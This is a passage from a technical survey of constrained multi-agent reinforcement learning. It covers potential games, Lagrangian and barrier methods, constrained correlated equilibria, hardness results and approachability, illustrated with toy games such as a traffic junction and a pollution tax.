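Jordan and colleagues conclude that a constraint adds a factor of 1/ε² to the sample complexity of both turn-taking and independent learning. For turn-taking, they compare Nash-CA with the version of CA-CMPG that stays safe while it explores. With a simulator, the constraint doesn't change the power of ε, although it adds other factors. For independent learning, they use the 1/ε⁵ rate in the comparison rather than the faster 1/ε⁴·⁵. iProxCMPG needs more samples than the safe version of CA-CMPG and,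 unlike that version, doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

These are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller. *Independent Learning in Markov Potential Games* points out that nobody has proved that independent learning must be slower than centralised learning. Independent agents also all learn from the same episodes, while under turn-taking most of them wait, and the table doesn't show this advantage. The hidden factors in iProxCMPG's bound are polynomial in the number of agents, so the algorithm also avoids the exponential growth of a search over joint actions.

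### The coordination that remains

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring all agents to run the same algorithm "may be seen as implicit coordination". The agents must share more than the algorithm.

**The algorithm and its step sizes.** A driver who skips the cost steps will end up always going. The other driver, if it still follows the rules, will end up going only about 10% of the time, as the careful driver did beside an outsider. A self-interested driver would therefore drop the cost steps first.

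Agents may be tempted to take larger reward steps for a similar reason, since any lead tends to grow. If they use different step sizes, their updates still move in a direction that increases the potential, but together they no longer form the gradient step used in the proof.

The prescribed η also depends on the number of agents, so each agent must know how many others there are. For two agents with two actions each and γ = 0.9, the formula gives L = 7,200 and η ≈ 0.00007.

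**All agents must observe the same cost** because they have to switch between reward and cost at the same moment. The hazard game doesn't meet this requirement, since only agent 1 incurs the cost. If the agents share a cost but have different thresholds, Jordan and colleagues suggest using the strictest one, which works only if the agents disclose their thresholds. They leave the case where agents have different costs to future work. Agents that already receive a cost signal would have little reason to ignore it, but a self-interested agent doesn't have to act on it.

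Someone has to find a strictly feasible joint policy, meaning one below the limit, and every agent has to start with its part of that policy. Each driver would prefer to start at 0.3 while the other starts at 0.2.

At the end of each inner loop, the agents must all pick the policy from the same randomly drawn step, since parts of two safe joint policies can combine into an unsafe one. Jordan and colleagues state this requirement in a remark in their appendix. The agents could easily meet it by agreeing on a random seed before training, but some definitions of independent learning rule out any shared random signal. A self-interested driver would also rather choose its favourite candidate policy than accept the random draw.

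Every agent must hold its policy fixed during a batch and update at the same time as the others. This is probably the easiest rule to follow, since an agent that updates mid-batch spoils its own estimates as well as those of the others.

A regulator could build most of these rules into the software of cars or power stations, but would then also have to decide who gives way. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) notes that existing methods enforce a shared cost without addressing which agents should absorb it. Its own method, LiRA, keeps the shared cost signal but learns how to divide responsibility to raise the agents' overall welfare. With iProxCMPG, the starting point and noise determine who gives way in the junction game.

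### The simulations

Jordan and colleagues tested the sampled algorithm on their pollution-tax and energy-market games. They used two, four and eight agents, episodes of ten steps, and ten runs for each setting.

In the pollution game, each factory chooses clean production, for a profit of 2, or dirty production, for a profit of 4. If at least one factory chooses dirty, the next state is polluted, and every factory pays a tax of 4 there. The tax favours clean production, but a minimum-production rule limits the expected number of clean choices in an episode to 12 across all factories. Two factories make 20 choices in an episode and eight make 80, but the limit is the same for both. The potential levelled off, and the factories approximately met the production requirement.

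In the energy market, each producer supplies between 0 and 4 units to a grid with five levels of demand. The next demand level depends on the total supply and on random factors such as weather. Each unit supplied costs the system 1, and the total cost is limited to 16 per episode. The potential again levelled off, and the producers kept within the limit on average.

The experiments used little training compared with what the theory calls for. Both games used 20 inner steps per update. Training in the pollution game took 20 updates with batches of 1,000 to 2,500 episodes, or 400,000 to a million episodes per run. Training in the energy market game took 60 updates with batches of 100 to 200 episodes, or at most 240,000 episodes per run. All 60 runs took less than four hours in total on a cluster of 15 four-core processors.

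But the tested procedure differs from the one in the theorem. The agents kept the last policy of each inner loop instead of drawing one at random, so they didn't need a common index, but the guarantee no longer applies. The tolerance δₖ was zero throughout. The outer step size η was 0.1, more than a thousand times the value the formula gives for two factories. Jordan and colleagues tuned the inner step sizes by hand and made them smaller for larger groups.

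The pollution game is also not a Markov potential game if factories may react to the state, which the algorithm allows. Suppose factory 1 always produces cleanly in the polluted state, and factory 2 always produces cleanly in the unpolluted one. Each then changes its remaining choice in turn:

1. Both start clean everywhere and earn 20 each. Factory 1 switches to dirty in the unpolluted state, and its reward falls by 10.
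2. Factory 2 switches to dirty in the polluted state and gains 2.
3. Factory 1 switches back to clean and gains 34, because the pollution never begins.
4. Factory 2 switches back and gains nothing.

The factories are back where they started, but a potential would have had to rise by 26, so the game can't have one. Jordan and colleagues rely on a condition from Narasimha and colleagues (2022) for rewards that split into a state part and an action part. That condition doesn't account for how one factory's pollution changes the others' behavior. The energy market has the same problem, because today's supply affects the demand that the other producers will respond to. The pollution game also always starts unpolluted, which makes the constant D infinite. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the pollution experiment, and the experiment's success is evidence that the method can work where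 the theorem doesn't apply.

### Later algorithms

The clearest improvement since 2024 applies to games with a single step. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* replaces the nested loops with a logarithmic barrier. In the junction game, each driver adds η log(0.1 − pq) to its reward, where η now sets the strength of the barrier. This term falls towards minus infinity as the chance of a collision approaches the limit. All players share the same barrier, so the game still has a potential, and the players' separate gradient steps again add up to a joint step.

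The players shrink their steps as they approach the limit, so each joint step leaves at least half of the remaining slack. Every policy they play is therefore feasible, which iProxCMPG doesn't guarantee, and they don't need a random draw. With η = 0.01 and an equal start, the drivers would settle at about 0.311, where the chance of a collision is 0.097.

With exact gradients, the method needs on the order of 1/ε³ steps, compared with 1/ε⁴ for iProxCMPG and 1/ε² for a comparable method without constraints. The possible gains fell to zero and the players never left the feasible region in both a two-player test with the constraint x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15 and the five-player routing game.

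The players still need much of the same coordination. They must start from a strictly feasible point and compute the same step size from the shared slack, the number of players and bounds on the gradients. Each must also choose to include the barrier, and a driver who leaves it out can again push the other aside. As in the 2024 theorem, the guarantee holds for some step, not necessarily the last. Extending the method to noisy estimates and to Markov games remains an open problem.

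Other recent work removes one requirement but has other limitations. Feng and colleagues' method needs no feasible start, but their convergence claim fails in the junction game. They reach their rate of 1/ε⁵ only with a turn-taking solver, and they incorrectly describe it as equal to iProxCMPG's rate, which is 1/ε⁷. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) lets players learn from their payoffs alone, without a potential, in a class of one-step games. It requires the shared constraints to be linear, which excludes pq ≤ 0.1.

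Two papers extend independent learning in games without cost limits. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers agents who can't see the full state, provided that no agent's actions affect another's state. Its sample bound is quasi-polynomial, slightly worse than polynomial. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) seeks guarantees that hold with high probability instead of on average, including for agents that update at different times. Results for agents with a shared cost limit still assume that the agents update at the same time, and their guarantees still hold only on average.

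## Games without a potential function

The algorithms for potential games stop because every accepted change raises a bounded potential function. Without one, agents who keep improving their own policies can cycle through the same policies indefinitely. This can happen in the game between the first driver, who must keep the chance of a collision at or below 0.1, and the patrol car, which has no such constraint and gains by going only when the first driver goes.

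Suppose the first driver and the patrol car both start by waiting. The first driver switches to going and gains 1, then the patrol car does the same and gains 1. The first driver switches back to waiting and loses 1, then the patrol car switches back and gains 1. Both are waiting again, but a potential function would have risen by 2, so this game has none. It still has a constrained equilibrium, in which the first driver goes half the time and the patrol car goes a fifth of the time. Several methods search for such equilibria, but some leave out cost limits and others meet them only on average.

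### When the potential is nearly right

Das and Eksin (2024), in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, allow the potential to be wrong by a bounded amount. A function Φ is an α-potential if, whenever one agent changes its policy,

| [Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π)] − [Rᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(π)] | ≤ α.

(Here α is the error in the potential, not a cost threshold.) A feasible joint policy that maximises Φ is then an approximate equilibrium. If one agent switches to another feasible policy, Φ cannot rise, so the agent gains at most α. The argument requires a feasible joint policy and a continuous Φ, but not a Slater condition.

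To find an approximate equilibrium, Das and Eksin adapt the turn-taking algorithm of Alatur and colleagues to discounted rewards and several cost limits. As before, an agent adopts a new policy only if its true gain exceeds ε/4, so Φ rises by more than ε/4 − α. This is certain to be progress only if ε > 4α. With rewards between −1 and 1, n agents need at most

4n(α + 2/(1−γ)) / (ε − 4α)

rounds. (The theorem allows each call to the solver a failure probability 16 times too large for the overall confidence it states. Correcting this only increases the number of samples.)

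Das and Eksin point out that every Markov game has an α-potential for some α. But a constant Φ qualifies if α is the largest gain any agent could make alone, and with an error that large, every feasible policy counts as an equilibrium. In matching pennies, no Φ gives a smaller α. The players can cycle through the four outcomes, with each move gaining 2 for the player who makes it. The changes in Φ around the cycle must sum to zero, so at least one differs from the player's gain by 2 or more. Since no player can gain more than 2, every policy in this game trivially meets the theorem's guarantee.

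The result is useful when the conflict is small. Suppose the two drivers in the junction game also bet 0.01 on whether they will make the same choice. With Φ = p + q, the error is at most 0.02. A 0.02-approximate equilibrium therefore exists, and the algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium for any ε above 0.08. At ε = 0.1, the bound on the number of rounds is about five times what it would be without the bet.

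The error α affects only the rewards. Das and Eksin assume that each agent has a solver that always returns a policy within the cost limits, so every policy the agents adopt is feasible, even if the potential function approximates the game poorly. The earlier algorithm's other requirements still apply, and α must be known. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* does not require agents to take turns, but its setting has no cost limits.

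### Recommendations from a referee

A correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that agents randomise separately. A referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by replacing its recommended actions with others while everyone else obeys.

*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. Each earns 8 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player earns 10 and the other earns 3. The referee chooses with equal probability between "both peaceful", "only the first aggressive" and "only the second aggressive". Each player's expected payoff is then 7, compared with 6 in the equilibrium where both randomise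 independently. The recommendations have to be private, because a player told to be peaceful obeys only while the other may have been told to be aggressive. If both knew that both had been told to be peaceful, each would want to switch.

Chen and colleagues extend the definition to games with limits. A constrained correlated equilibrium is a feasible joint policy in which no agent can gain by modifying its recommendations in a way that keeps the joint policy feasible. The modifications can be random, which matters when there are limits. Suppose a traffic light at the junction gives each driver green half the time and never shows green to both. A driver who ran every red light would collide half the time, so that change is not feasible. But a driver who runs one red light in five raises the chance of a collision only to 0.1, the limit, and gains 0.1. The traffic light is therefore not a constrained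 correlated equilibrium. If both drivers run one red light in five, the chance of a collision is 0.2, which is over the limit.

A light that shows green to both drivers 10% of the time, and otherwise alternates, is a constrained correlated equilibrium. The collisions when both drivers have green already use up the limit, and crossing on red always causes a collision because the other driver has green. To cross on red without exceeding the limit, a driver would have to give up some crossings on green. Most crossings on green are harmless, so the driver would lose more than they gained.

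An agent could base its modifications on the whole history of play. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves that it is enough to check mixtures of deterministic modifications that depend only on the time step, the current state and the recommendation. For example, a driver who decides once per episode, with probability one fifth, to run every red light has the same expected reward and cost as one who runs each red light with probability one fifth. Finding an agent's best deviation is then a linear programme, though it has a variable for every deterministic modification.

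### Private limits and shared limits

A referee cannot protect one agent from another that has no reason to follow its recommendations. If agent 2 in the hazard game has to respect only its own limits, it will ignore the referee and push every time, so the game has no constrained correlated equilibrium either.

Ni and colleagues give a one-step example in which both players have constraints. Each chooses 1 or 2, and both earn a reward of 1 if the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 2. The first player's constraint is that both choose 1 at least half the time, and the second player's is that the rewarded pair of actions occurs at least a third of the time. A referee can satisfy both constraints, but the second player then gains by always choosing 2, which satisfies its own constraint and violates the first player's.

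They conclude that a strong Slater condition is necessary when limits are private. Under this condition, each agent can modify any joint policy to meet its own limits with room to spare. The example shows that an equilibrium may not exist without the condition, but some games that fail it still have one, such as the hazard game when pushing brings agent 2 no reward.

For limits that all agents share, Ni and colleagues state a weaker condition. Wherever a policy is exactly at a limit, each agent must have a feasible mixture that gives some weight to every one of its deterministic modifications. But their existence proof has a gap. They define one map per player, which moves a policy towards that player's best modification, and look for a fixed point of the union of these maps. A policy is a fixed point of the union even if only one player cannot improve on it. In matching pennies, any pair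 of coin faces would therefore be a fixed point, because the winner has nothing to gain by changing, although the loser would gain by turning its coin over. The theorem may still be true, but it needs another proof.

With a continuum of states, even defining an equilibrium is difficult. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) obtains a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium as a limit of approximate equilibria, and describes equilibria with public signals in constrained games as very challenging.

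### Learning what to recommend

Chen and colleagues compute constrained correlated equilibria with a Lagrange multiplier method like the one Feng and colleagues use for potential games. In Chen's method, however, each agent has its own multipliers for its own constraints, and the solver finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of the game defined by the current multipliers. As in Feng's method, the algorithm returns one of the joint policies at random after T iterations.

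Strong duality holds here because it concerns one agent's modifications of a fixed joint policy. However, the proof also requires the strong Slater condition, which the hazard game does not satisfy.

For the solver, Chen and colleagues suggest V-learning, a decentralised algorithm for unconstrained games. The total number of samples is then of order H⁹|S|A²/ε⁴, compared with H⁵|S|A²/ε² for V-learning alone, where H is the number of steps in an episode and A is the largest number of actions any one agent has. Neither bound grows exponentially with the number of agents.

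According to the theorem, the returned policy's expected violation also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, counting only policies that are over the limit. The junction game is a counterexample, as it was to the similar claim by Feng and colleagues. When the price is below 1, the only correlated equilibrium is for both drivers to go. When it is above 1, the ordinary alternating light is a correlated equilibrium of the priced game, so the solver may return it. If it does, the drivers collide with certainty in one iteration out of ten, as before, and the average violation does not shrink.

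A referee could solve the problem in this game by secretly drawing one of the iterations before each episode. The drivers would then both see green 10% of the time and alternate otherwise, which is the constrained correlated equilibrium described above. But the theorem doesn't cover a secret draw, because it measures what each agent could gain under the policy that was drawn.

Chen and colleagues say their equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that computing a constrained correlated equilibrium is intractable when limits are private. Both claims could be true if the hard games fail the strong Slater condition, but the polynomial-time claim is unproven because of the flaw in the violation bound. Whether shared limits make the problem easier is an open question.

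In an earlier method, from *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hakami and Dehghan, 2014), agents learn while they play, using three updates that run at different speeds. The fastest makes an agent more likely to switch to actions that would have done better. A slower one, Q-learning, estimates the long-run value of actions, and the slowest adjusts the multipliers. Each agent must observe the others' actions. Hakami and Dehghan prove convergence in the long run but give no rate. Chen and colleagues object that the method finds an equilibrium of the game with multipliers, which may violate the constraints of the original game.

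Hakami and Dehghan introduce a trusted referee mainly as a convenient abstraction. In a repeated one-step game, regret-based learning can replace the referee, because the long-run frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Drivers who want to use such an equilibrium at a particular crossing still need a shared signal. A traffic light or a radio base station could provide one, but agents that cannot communicate or share random signals have no access to it.

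### Safety when prices keep moving

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) defines the solution as the whole sequence of policies that agents play while prices change. An existing solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the unconstrained game at the current prices. The agents play it for a fixed period, called an epoch, observe how far the costs are from their limits, and adjust the prices, without ever settling on a final policy.

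The paper states that the long-run average cost meets every limit with probability 1. It also states that the sequence of policies is a nonstationary constrained Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can earn more on average by using a different sequence that keeps the long-run averages within their limits. The method doesn't need a potential function, but it needs a solver for general games, and the paper gives no bound on how long that solver takes.

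*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* gives each agent private multipliers, which it updates from its own observations. The long-run guarantee allows every epoch to exceed a limit, as the game with the patrol car shows. Only the first driver has a limit, so only the first driver incurs a penalty λ per collision. If λ is below 1, both cars always go. If λ is above 1, the only equilibrium has the first driver going half the time and the patrol car going with probability 1/λ, so the chance of a collision is 1/(2λ). λ rises toward 5, where this chance equals the limit of 0.1 and the equilibrium is the constrained one from the start of this section. With exact costs and small steps in λ, it never reaches 5, so every epoch is over the limit even though the long-run average equals it.

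In the original junction game, where both drivers face the same price, the one iteration in ten in which both go becomes a whole epoch of collisions. The start is worse, because a price that begins at 0 and rises by 0.01 for each unit of excess takes 112 epochs to pass 1, and the drivers collide at every crossing until then. These early collisions don't violate the guarantee, because a long-run average gives no weight to any finite period. Whether a crossing is safe on a given day depends on the current policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

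Switching policies together also lets the agents coordinate. The clock is a shared signal, so two drivers can go in different epochs even though each randomises separately within an epoch. Agents with unsynchronised clocks would lose this benefit and might combine policies from different epochs.

In the hazard game, each push earns agent 2 a reward of 1 and adds 0.9 to agent 1's expected cost. If a shared multiplier penalizes both agents for agent 1's cost, pushing stops being worthwhile for agent 2 once the multiplier exceeds about 1.11. If the multiplier is private, it penalizes only agent 1, so agent 2 keeps pushing and the multiplier grows without limit. Private multipliers can therefore lead to a feasible equilibrium only if each agent can control its own cost, or if the others happen to have no reason to raise it.

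In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use multiplier updates for games with uncertain transition probabilities. An exact equilibrium is hard to compute, so they define a relaxed one. Their method recovers the exact equilibrium only when the relaxation is tight.

### Agents whose states evolve separately

Some games are easier because no agent can affect another agent's state. *Learning ϵ-Nash Equilibrium Stationary Policies in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Qin and Etesami, 2024) gives the example of households with solar panels and batteries. The energy in a household's battery depends on that household's consumption and the local weather, but the price of extra electricity depends on everyone's demand.

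When the agents' states evolve separately, the long-run probability of a joint state and action is the product of the agents' individual occupancy measures. An agent's average reward is therefore linear in its own occupancy measure when the others' are fixed, and the game becomes a static one in which each agent chooses a point in a convex set.

The agents don't know their own transition probabilities at first and cannot see one another's states or actions. In Qin and Etesami's algorithm, each agent keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and updates its occupancy measure by mirror descent, a form of gradient step that stays within the allowed set. All agents hold their policies fixed during an episode, and they receive a simple signal when it ends.

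Convergence requires an equilibrium ρ\* that is variationally stable. In the usual strict form of this condition,

Σᵢ ⟨ρᵢ − ρᵢ\*, gᵢ(ρ)⟩ ≤ 0,

with equality only at ρ\*, where gᵢ(ρ) is the gradient of agent i's reward with respect to its own occupancy measure. In other words, if every agent follows its own gradient, the joint step points on balance towards ρ\*. Under this condition, the agents eventually reach an ε-Nash policy with high probability, but the theorem does not say how soon. Matching pennies fails the test because the sum is zero everywhere, so the players circle the equilibrium.

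The strict condition also limits which equilibria the agents can reach, because it implies that each agent has only one best response at ρ\*. Since rewards are linear in an agent's own occupancy measure, a unique best response is always a corner of the allowed set, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. Safety limits often require random policies, such as going 10% of the time.

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) removes the episodes and the signal. Each agent updates after every step, using a single observation. Its average regret, which is how much more it could have earned per step with the best fixed policy, falls as 1/√T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the agents' own state spaces rather than the much larger joint one, and it doesn't require variational stability.

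When every agent's average regret is small, the empirical distribution of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is weaker than a correlated equilibrium because each agent must decide whether to follow a mediator's recommendation before hearing it. Under variational stability and with decreasing step sizes, the agents' current policies also converge to an ε-Nash policy.

Neither learning paper includes cost constraints, although the independent-state model of Altman and colleagues did. Zhang (2019) proves that constrained equilibria exist under certain conditions, even with infinitely many states and unbounded costs. A limit on an agent's own behaviour, such as a household's energy use, would be relatively easy to add, because it is one more linear constraint on that agent's occupancy measure. A limit on total demand would be harder, because each household's allowed set would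 change as the others learned.

### Opposed players with a limit

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games rarely have a potential, but without cost limits the minimax theorem makes them tractable. Each player can guarantee a certain expected payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the other does, and it does not matter who commits to a strategy first.

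This still holds if each limit covers only one player's behaviour. Suppose the first player in matching pennies wins when the coins match, but may show heads at most 30% of the time. Its best strategy is to show heads exactly 30% of the time. The second player then does best by always showing heads, and the first player expects to lose 0.4 per round. The limit changes the game's value from 0 to −0.4, but linear programming can still find it.

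A coupled limit can destroy the value. Suppose each driver at the junction wants only to get ahead of the other, so the first earns p − q and the second earns q − p, and both must respect pq ≤ 0.1. If the first driver commits to always going, the second can go only 10% of the time, and the first earns 0.9. If the second commits first, the first earns −0.9. Whoever commits first wins, because committing shrinks the other's feasible set. If both try it, they are certain to collide. (This game happens to have a potential, p + q, but that doesn't restore a single value.)

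Some learning methods apply to constrained zero-sum games in which the players' states evolve separately and neither player knows the transition probabilities. These methods use occupancy measures to restate the game as a search for a saddle point, where neither player can improve by changing strategy alone, and a Lagrange multiplier to penalize violations of the constraint. The players use optimistic estimates of what they have not yet explored. Regret and total violation over T episodes then both grow roughly as √T, so the average violation per episode tends to zero, although individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

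### What independent learners cannot do in general

Each of these methods relies on special structure, a referee or a powerful solver. Foster, Golowich and Kakade proved in 2023 that independent learners need such help in general. They asked whether all the agents in a Markov game could run an algorithm independently and each be guaranteed that its average regret tends to zero. They measured regret against every fixed policy, including policies that depend on the history of play.

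The first result shows that no polynomial-time algorithm has this property, assuming that PPAD-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. PPAD is a class of search problems, and finding a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in it. The result holds even if the designer knows the whole game, the number of players is a small constant and one central program controls all of them. The second result needs no computational assumption. If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of players to achieve vanishing regret, however much computation it uses.

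The proof of the first result uses the record of play. After T episodes with little regret, this record is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only T joint policies, and the agents randomise separately in each one. Foster and colleagues show how to use such a short mixture to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-step game, so an efficient learning algorithm would solve a PPAD-hard problem efficiently.

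The theorem does not rule out learning in potential games or in games where states evolve separately, nor does it rule out algorithms that compete only with policies based on the current state. V-learning can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently because the policy it returns need not be a short mixture of this kind. But that policy depends on more than the current state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis et al., 2022) shows why this is hard to avoid: computing even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium whose policy depends only on the current state is intractable, including in games where two players take turns.

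Adding constraints cannot make the general problem easier. Any unconstrained game becomes a constrained one if every action has cost 0 and the limit is 1. All policies are then strictly feasible, so every Slater condition holds, and the equilibria are unchanged. An efficient algorithm for all constrained games would therefore also solve all unconstrained games, which the hardness results rule out.

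A constraint can still make a particular game trivial. In another example from Ni and colleagues, two players have two actions each, and each of the four action pairs must be played at least a quarter of the time. Only the uniform distribution is feasible, so it is an equilibrium. Constraints can also make an easy game hard, as anytime constraints do in two-player zero-sum games, though McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria.

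## Guarantees that hold against any opponent

The learning methods described so far assume, for example, that the other agents run the same algorithm or respect the same limit. An agent that assumes nothing about the others can still guarantee some things, but how much it can guarantee depends mainly on whether its limit must hold in every episode or only on average over many episodes.

### Worst-case policies

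A worst-case policy for agent i keeps its cost within the limit whatever the others do:

Cᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ αᵢ for every π₋ᵢ.

In the junction game, a driver who must stay within the collision limit against any opponent can go with probability at most 0.1. A driver who goes with the symmetric equilibrium probability of 0.316 collides about three times as often as the limit allows if the other driver always goes. Going with probability 0.1 avoids this risk but gives up more than two thirds of the equilibrium reward, even if the other driver is careful.

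Checking whether a given policy is safe in this sense is easy. Once agent i's policy is fixed, the other agents together face an ordinary decision process in which they try to maximize agent i's cost. This process has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the others gain nothing from a shared signal or a long memory. To find out whether any safe policy exists, agent i can solve the same kind of zero-sum game that Feng and colleagues use to test the Slater condition.

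Finding the safe policy with the highest worst-case reward is harder. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh point out that the opponent that most reduces an agent's reward may not be the one that most reduces its safety. For a merging car, a slow driver may be the worst case for travel time and an aggressive one the worst case for collisions. A Lagrangian combines reward and weighted cost into one objective, so it considers a single opponent that makes the combination as bad as possible. This is a different problem, and strong duality fails. They instead subtract a large penalty from the reward only when the policy breaks the safety limit.

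Their algorithm chooses the adversary's policy as well as the agent's during training, so it suits a simulator or a test track better than a public road. The earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning With Dual Robustness* also presents a method based on constrained two-player zero-sum Markov games.

### When no worst-case policy exists

In the hazard game, agent 1 has no worst-case policy, because it cannot meet its limit if agent 2 always pushes. Averaging over many episodes doesn't help, because agent 2 can push in all of them.

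The water tank example fails differently, because the pump operator has a safe response to each fixed behaviour of the drain, but no single pumping probability is safe against all of them.

In *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021) call a target satisfiable if one policy meets it against every opponent, and response-satisfiable if the agent could meet it after learning the opponent's policy. The tank's target is response-satisfiable but not satisfiable, which is possible because the tank has two limits.

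The pump operator can still keep the long-run average change in water level within its limits if it sees the level and runs the pump only when the level is below its starting point. When the level is at the starting point, the pump is off, so the level stays the same or falls by one unit. When the level is one unit lower, the pump runs, so the level stays the same or returns to the start. The level therefore never moves more than one unit from the start, whatever the drain operator does, and the average change after t rounds is at most 1/t in magnitude. The change in a single round can still be a full unit, which is outside the limits of −0.4 and 0.4.

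### Steering a long-run average

Blackwell (1956) worked out when a player can make its average payoff vector approach a target set. Each round produces one vector of payoffs, such as a reward and several costs, and the average is taken over rounds. By his theorem, as stated in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the player can approach a closed convex set exactly when it can approach every half-space that contains the set. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

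The player's strategy follows from this condition. Let Wₜ be the average after t rounds, y the nearest point of the target set, and dₜ the distance between them. The flat boundary through y, at right angles to the line from y to Wₜ, has the whole target set on its far side. The player chooses an action that puts the next expected payoff on that side too, whatever the opponent does. If D is the largest possible distance between a payoff and a point of the target set, then expanding the square gives, in expectation,

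(t+1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ t² dₜ² + D².

We can drop the cross term because the expected payoff is on the far side of the boundary. Summing these inequalities shows that the distance shrinks at least as fast as D/√t.

Each step involves only one number, the payoff's position relative to the boundary, so the minimax theorem applies. If the player has a good response to each of the opponent's strategies, it also has one action that works against all of them. Response-satisfiability is therefore enough for guarantees about averages.

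Shimkin and Shwartz extended approachability to Markov games in 1993. Yu and colleagues gave an efficient learning algorithm for games with unknown transitions. After each episode, the agent finds the direction from its average payoff to the target and uses that direction to combine the rewards and costs into one number. It then plays a minimax policy for the resulting zero-sum game, estimated from the data so far and adjusted to encourage exploration. After K episodes of H steps, the distance to the target is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

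√( min(d,S) d H⁴ S A B / K ),

where d is the number of rewards and costs, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions available to the agent and its opponent. Halving the distance takes four times as many episodes. If the target is out of reach by some amount δ, the same algorithm gets within δ plus this error without knowing δ in advance.

The agent must see the opponent's actions, which independent learners cannot do. Several opponents also count as a single opponent whose actions are all the combinations of their individual actions, so with ten other drivers who can each go or wait, B is 2^10 = 1,024.

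### Why hindsight asks too much

An agent would also like to earn more when the others happen to be easy to deal with. Without constraints, a player in a repeated one-step game can earn as much on average, in the long run, as the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that this guarantee is impossible in general when the player must also keep an average cost within a limit.

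In one example, the agent chooses top or bottom and the opponent chooses left or right. The agent's average penalty must be at most 0.

| Agent's action | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Bottom | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

If the opponent plays right at most half the time, an agent that always plays top earns 1 and meets the limit. The opponent can exploit this by playing right until the agent has chosen top in at most three quarters of all rounds so far, then playing left for the same number of rounds and repeating the cycle. If the agent's share of top never falls that low, the opponent keeps playing right and the average penalty is well above 0. If it does, the opponent has played right exactly half the time by the end of the cycle, so always playing top would have earned 1 within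 the limit. But the agent has chosen top in at most seven eighths of the rounds and earned at most 7/8.

Mannor and colleagues also find a weaker target that the agent can reach. Let r\*(q) be the best reward within the limit when the opponent's overall frequencies of play are q. The agent can attain the closed convex hull of r\*, which is essentially the largest convex function that never exceeds r\*. When there is only one limit, the agent cannot attain any higher continuous target. In their example, the hull is 1 − q, where q is how often the opponent plays right. At q = 1/2, the agent can guarantee only half of the best reward in hindsight.

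For a driver at the junction, r\*(q) is the smaller of 1 and 0.1/q, where q is how often the other driver goes. The convex hull is 1 − 2.5q up to q = 0.2 and 0.1/q after that. Suppose the other driver goes 20% of the time for the first half of the period and then always waits. In the first half, the driver can go at most half the time without exceeding the limit. In the second half it can always go, so it earns 0.75 on average. The other driver went 10% of the time over the whole period, so always going would have earned 1 and met the limit exactly. But a driver who always went in the first half would have been relying on the other driver to start waiting later.

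The attainable target is still useful. It gives 0.2 against a driver who goes half the time, while the worst-case policy gives 0.1. Both give 0.1 against a driver who always goes.

To reach the target, the agent forecasts the opponent's next action and plays its best feasible response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that the other driver goes in about 20% of the rounds where the agent predicts a 20% chance of it. Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient calibrated forecaster, so they also tried heuristics that need less computation on a controller that puts a computer's processor to sleep while limiting delays for the user.

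The impossibility comes from the penalty depending on both players' actions together. If the penalty depends only on the agent's own actions, r\* is convex and the agent can match it. The same is true if the penalty depends only on the opponent's actions and always stays within the limit. For example, a transmitter with a limit on its own power can match the best reward in hindsight in such a repeated game. A driver with a limit on collisions generally can't, because collisions also depend on what other drivers do.

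### Constrained decision processes with changing costs

The same obstacle arises in CMDPs whose costs may change adversarially between episodes. One response is to accept less reward. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) reports that existing methods make the average violation tend to zero while earning at least a fraction of order ρ/(1+ρ) of the constrained optimum, where ρ measures how far below the limit the agent can stay.

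A simple mixture shows where such a fraction can come from. Suppose the agent has a safe policy that always stays ρ below the limit, and the best policy never exceeds the limit by more than 1. If the agent follows the best policy with probability ρ/(1+ρ) and the safe one otherwise, the expected excess is at most

ρ/(1+ρ) × 1 − 1/(1+ρ) × ρ = 0.

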